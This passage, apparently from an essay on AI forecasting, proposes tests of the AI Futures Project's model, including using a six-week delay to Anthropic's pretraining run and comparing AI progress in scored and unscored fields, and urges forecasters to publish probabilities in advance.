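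Anthropic's six-week delay to its next pretraining run is a smaller test. Researchers will still have AI assistance and chips for experiments. If the models improve nearly as fast as before, software is driving most of the recent progress, as the AIFM assumes. If improvement slows sharply, larger training runs matter more than the AIFM assumes, and the estimate that the delay will set progress back two or three days is too low.

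Testing the step beyond research automation requires different data. Forecasters could compare how quickly AI improves on Anthropic's index with how quickly it improves at work that lacks automatic scoring, in fields where AI companies have little data. Naam's figures on AI use inside OpenAI and Google are a start, although they also come from work at AI companies. If AI improved more slowly in those fields while research sped up, that would support the sceptics, and the AIFM would need a separate equation for the step beyond research automation.

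Each forecaster should publish the probability that their model gives to each outcome before any of these results arrive. The AI Futures Project could measure how surprised it was in November only because it had published its model's probabilities in August.
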